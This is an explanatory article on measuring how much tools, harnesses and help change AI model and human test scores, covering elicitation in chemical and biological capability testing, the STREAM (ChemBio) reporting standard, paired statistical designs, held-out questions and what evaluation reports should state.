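Examiners who test a person with and without help have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the pass mark is 70, and a candidate scores 50 alone and 95 with an AI assistant. She passes if the examiners average the two scores, which gives 72.5, but fails if she has to pass each part. Requiring a pass on each part makes sense when people in the job sometimes have to work without the assistant, as they do in medicine. If the assistant is always available, the examiners may not need the unaided part.

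If the assistant can pass alone, a candidate can score 95 on the aided part by copying it. Examiners could include some cases where they know the assistant is wrong and see which candidates notice. They would have to recheck those cases whenever the assistant changed.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

For most purposes, a score that is slightly too low does limited harm. It can do much more harm in a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a weak harness makes the model look safer than it is. A model given a confusing prompt, no tools and one short attempt may fail a task that an attacker with a better set-up could get it to complete. Claude Opus 4.6's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers changed its harness. If that game had been a test of a dangerous ability, the first score would have wrongly suggested that the model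 lacked it.

Evaluators therefore work hard at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They rewrite prompts, add tools, improve the harness and raise the budget. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, cites work from 2023 in which single improvements of this kind raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Attackers can use many of the same techniques, especially on models whose parameters they can download.

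Two invented examples in *STREAM (ChemBio)* show how the choice of test conditions could change an evaluation's conclusion. In one, evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model can't solve laboratory problems at an expert's level. In the other, a model scores 47.3% in standard conditions, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with the better harness, a larger budget and the best of five answers. If the 60% threshold applied to this model, the first two scores would count as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level ability, but the third would not.

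The third result comes from changing both the budget and the scoring, so a reader can't tell which mattered more. This may not matter to evaluators who only want to know whether the model can reach 60%, but those who want to know how hard that would be for an attacker would need to change one thing at a time.

#### Safeguards and refusals

If evaluators count refusals as failures, a model that refuses a dangerous question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Evaluators may then mistake a safeguard for a lack of knowledge, and attackers often find ways around safeguards. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should state which safeguards were active, whether anyone tried to get past them, and how often refusals affected the result.

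Ideally, evaluators test the model both with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards usually gives a better idea of what the model knows, but it doesn't always score higher. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, one model did better with its safeguards, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had damaged other abilities.

#### What a low score can prove

A high score on a test with help shows that the model can do the task, unless the help did it instead. If evaluators put an expert's complete laboratory procedure into the prompt, they are testing whether the model can follow instructions. The help should be something a plausible attacker could get, such as a public database or a standard harness.

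A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because it shows only the best result the evaluators reached with their time and methods, and someone else may later do better. Failure on an easy test with a lot of help is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure on a hard test. If a model with good tools and many attempts still can't answer questions that a science graduate finds simple, it probably can't guide an expert's work.

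Because methods keep improving after a model's release, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to predict how much better the model might do in the next three to six months. For models that anyone can download, whose release developers often can't reverse, it also asks for a prediction covering the next 12 to 24 months. A cautious developer would act before a score reaches the danger level, to leave room for such improvements.

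The human baseline can cause the opposite mistake. If the experts had too little time or no reason to try hard, their scores will be too low, and the model will look more dangerous by comparison.

### Measuring the gain from help

For most of these purposes, it is useful to know how much of a score comes from the help. The most precise simple method is a paired design, in which the test-taker answers the same questions with and without help. For each question, evaluators subtract the score without help from the score with it. The average of these differences is the estimated assistance gain, and its standard error is

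SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. The standard error is a measure of how much the estimate would typically vary if the evaluators used other questions of the same kind.

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions with and without web search.

| Result (invented) | Number of questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 50 | 0 |
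| Right only with search | 20 | +1 |
| Right only without search | 8 | −1 |
| Wrong both times | 22 | 0 |

The model gets 58% right without search and 70% with it, so the gain is 12 points. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.518, which gives

SE = 0.518 / √100 = 0.052,

or 5.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2 to 22 points. Search probably helps, but the evaluators can't say whether it helps a little or a lot. To measure the gain to within 5 points either way, they would need about 410 questions.

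If the evaluators had used a different set of 100 questions for each condition, the standard error would have been about 6.8 points. The interval would have run from about −1 to 25, so they couldn't have ruled out that search made no difference. Using the same questions in both conditions helps because questions that are hard without search are often hard with it too, and subtracting the two scores for each question removes much of that shared difficulty.

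The table also shows eight questions that the model answered correctly without search but incorrectly with it. An evaluator who saw only the 12-point gain would miss these questions, which may be the most useful for improving the harness. Some of the changes in both directions could be due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on another run.

Evaluators can reduce that noise by running each question several times in each condition and averaging the scores before they subtract. The n in the formula is still the number of questions, so ten runs of 100 questions give an n of 100, not 1,000. Runs of the same question aren't independent, because a question that happens to suit the search engine will suit it every time.

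People tested on the same question with and without help may remember it the second time. To avoid this, evaluators can split the questions into two halves and give one group help on the first half and another group help on the second. Every person then works in both conditions, and nobody sees a question twice. When evaluators calculate the effect of help, they have to allow for differences between people as well as between questions.

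#### Keeping some questions back

Evaluators can also overestimate the gain from help if they improve the help using the same questions they later use for the final score. For example, they might notice that the model searches badly for drug names, add a hint about drug names to the prompt, and run the same questions again. Part of the improvement may not carry over to other questions.

The International Network recommends three separate sets of questions. Evaluators look closely at perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves. They then use 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result.

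This protects against false gains but makes the final estimate less precise. If our evaluators kept back only 25 of their 100 questions and got the same 12-point gain, the standard error would double to about 10 points, and the interval would run from about −8 to 32. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning questions matters more than their share of the total. With several thousand questions, evaluators could use a few hundred for tuning and keep the rest.

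Evaluators should also tune both conditions. If they spend two weeks on the prompt for the model with search and use a default prompt for the model without it, the measured gain from search will include the effect of that extra work on the prompt.

The standard error doesn't account for a wrong answer key, a leaked answer or a badly chosen harness. Any of these can shift the estimate, and adding more questions of the same kind won't correct the shift.

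### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to decide what a score means and to compare it with another one. For a test of a model, a report should state:

- what the test is meant to measure and what decision the score will inform;
- the exact version of the model, the company that ran it and the reasoning effort;
- the harness, the tools and any websites the evaluators blocked;
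- what the harness keeps from earlier steps;
- the limits on time, text, money and attempts, and how the evaluators turned several attempts into one score;
- which safeguards were active;
- the score without help on the same questions, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs;
- which questions the evaluators used to improve the set-up.

Most of this fits in a sentence or two. For the invented example, a report might state that the model scored 70% on 100 questions with web search and 58% without it, a gain of 12 points (95% interval 2 to 22). It could add that the model had one attempt and 50,000 tokens per question, that its safeguards were on, and that nobody had used these questions to tune the prompt.

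If the report compares the model with people, it needs similar detail about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty;
- any difference between their test and the model's, such as a shorter set of questions;
- how much time they had, and how much they used on a typical question;
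- what resources they could use, such as the internet or specialist software;
- how the researchers encouraged them to do well, for instance with a bonus.

These details also help a reader judge which of the three kinds of equality the comparison achieved.

Which people to compare a model with depends on the claim. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI with people in general, so they propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For tests of dangerous knowledge, experts are usually a more informative comparison, since the worry is that a model could stand in for an expert the attacker doesn't have. If a developer has no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires an explanation and some other way to interpret the score. For example, a panel of specialists could say in advance what result would worry them.

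Developers' promises have been less specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes statements from 2025 in which OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for releasing a model, and Anthropic promised to release key information about evaluation and deployment, apart from sensitive details. A company could arguably keep either promise without describing its harness or giving a score without tools.

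Some details, such as the method that got past a safeguard, could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. Readers have to trust that body, but they at least know that someone outside the company has checked.

The standard is weaker on the comparison that matters most here, between results under different conditions, such as with and without certain tools. It calls for developers to report these results, but they can get full credit without running such tests if they explain why. The grade also depends only on how fully a developer describes a test, so a poor harness described in complete detail could meet the requirement, although a specialist could tell from the description that it was poor.
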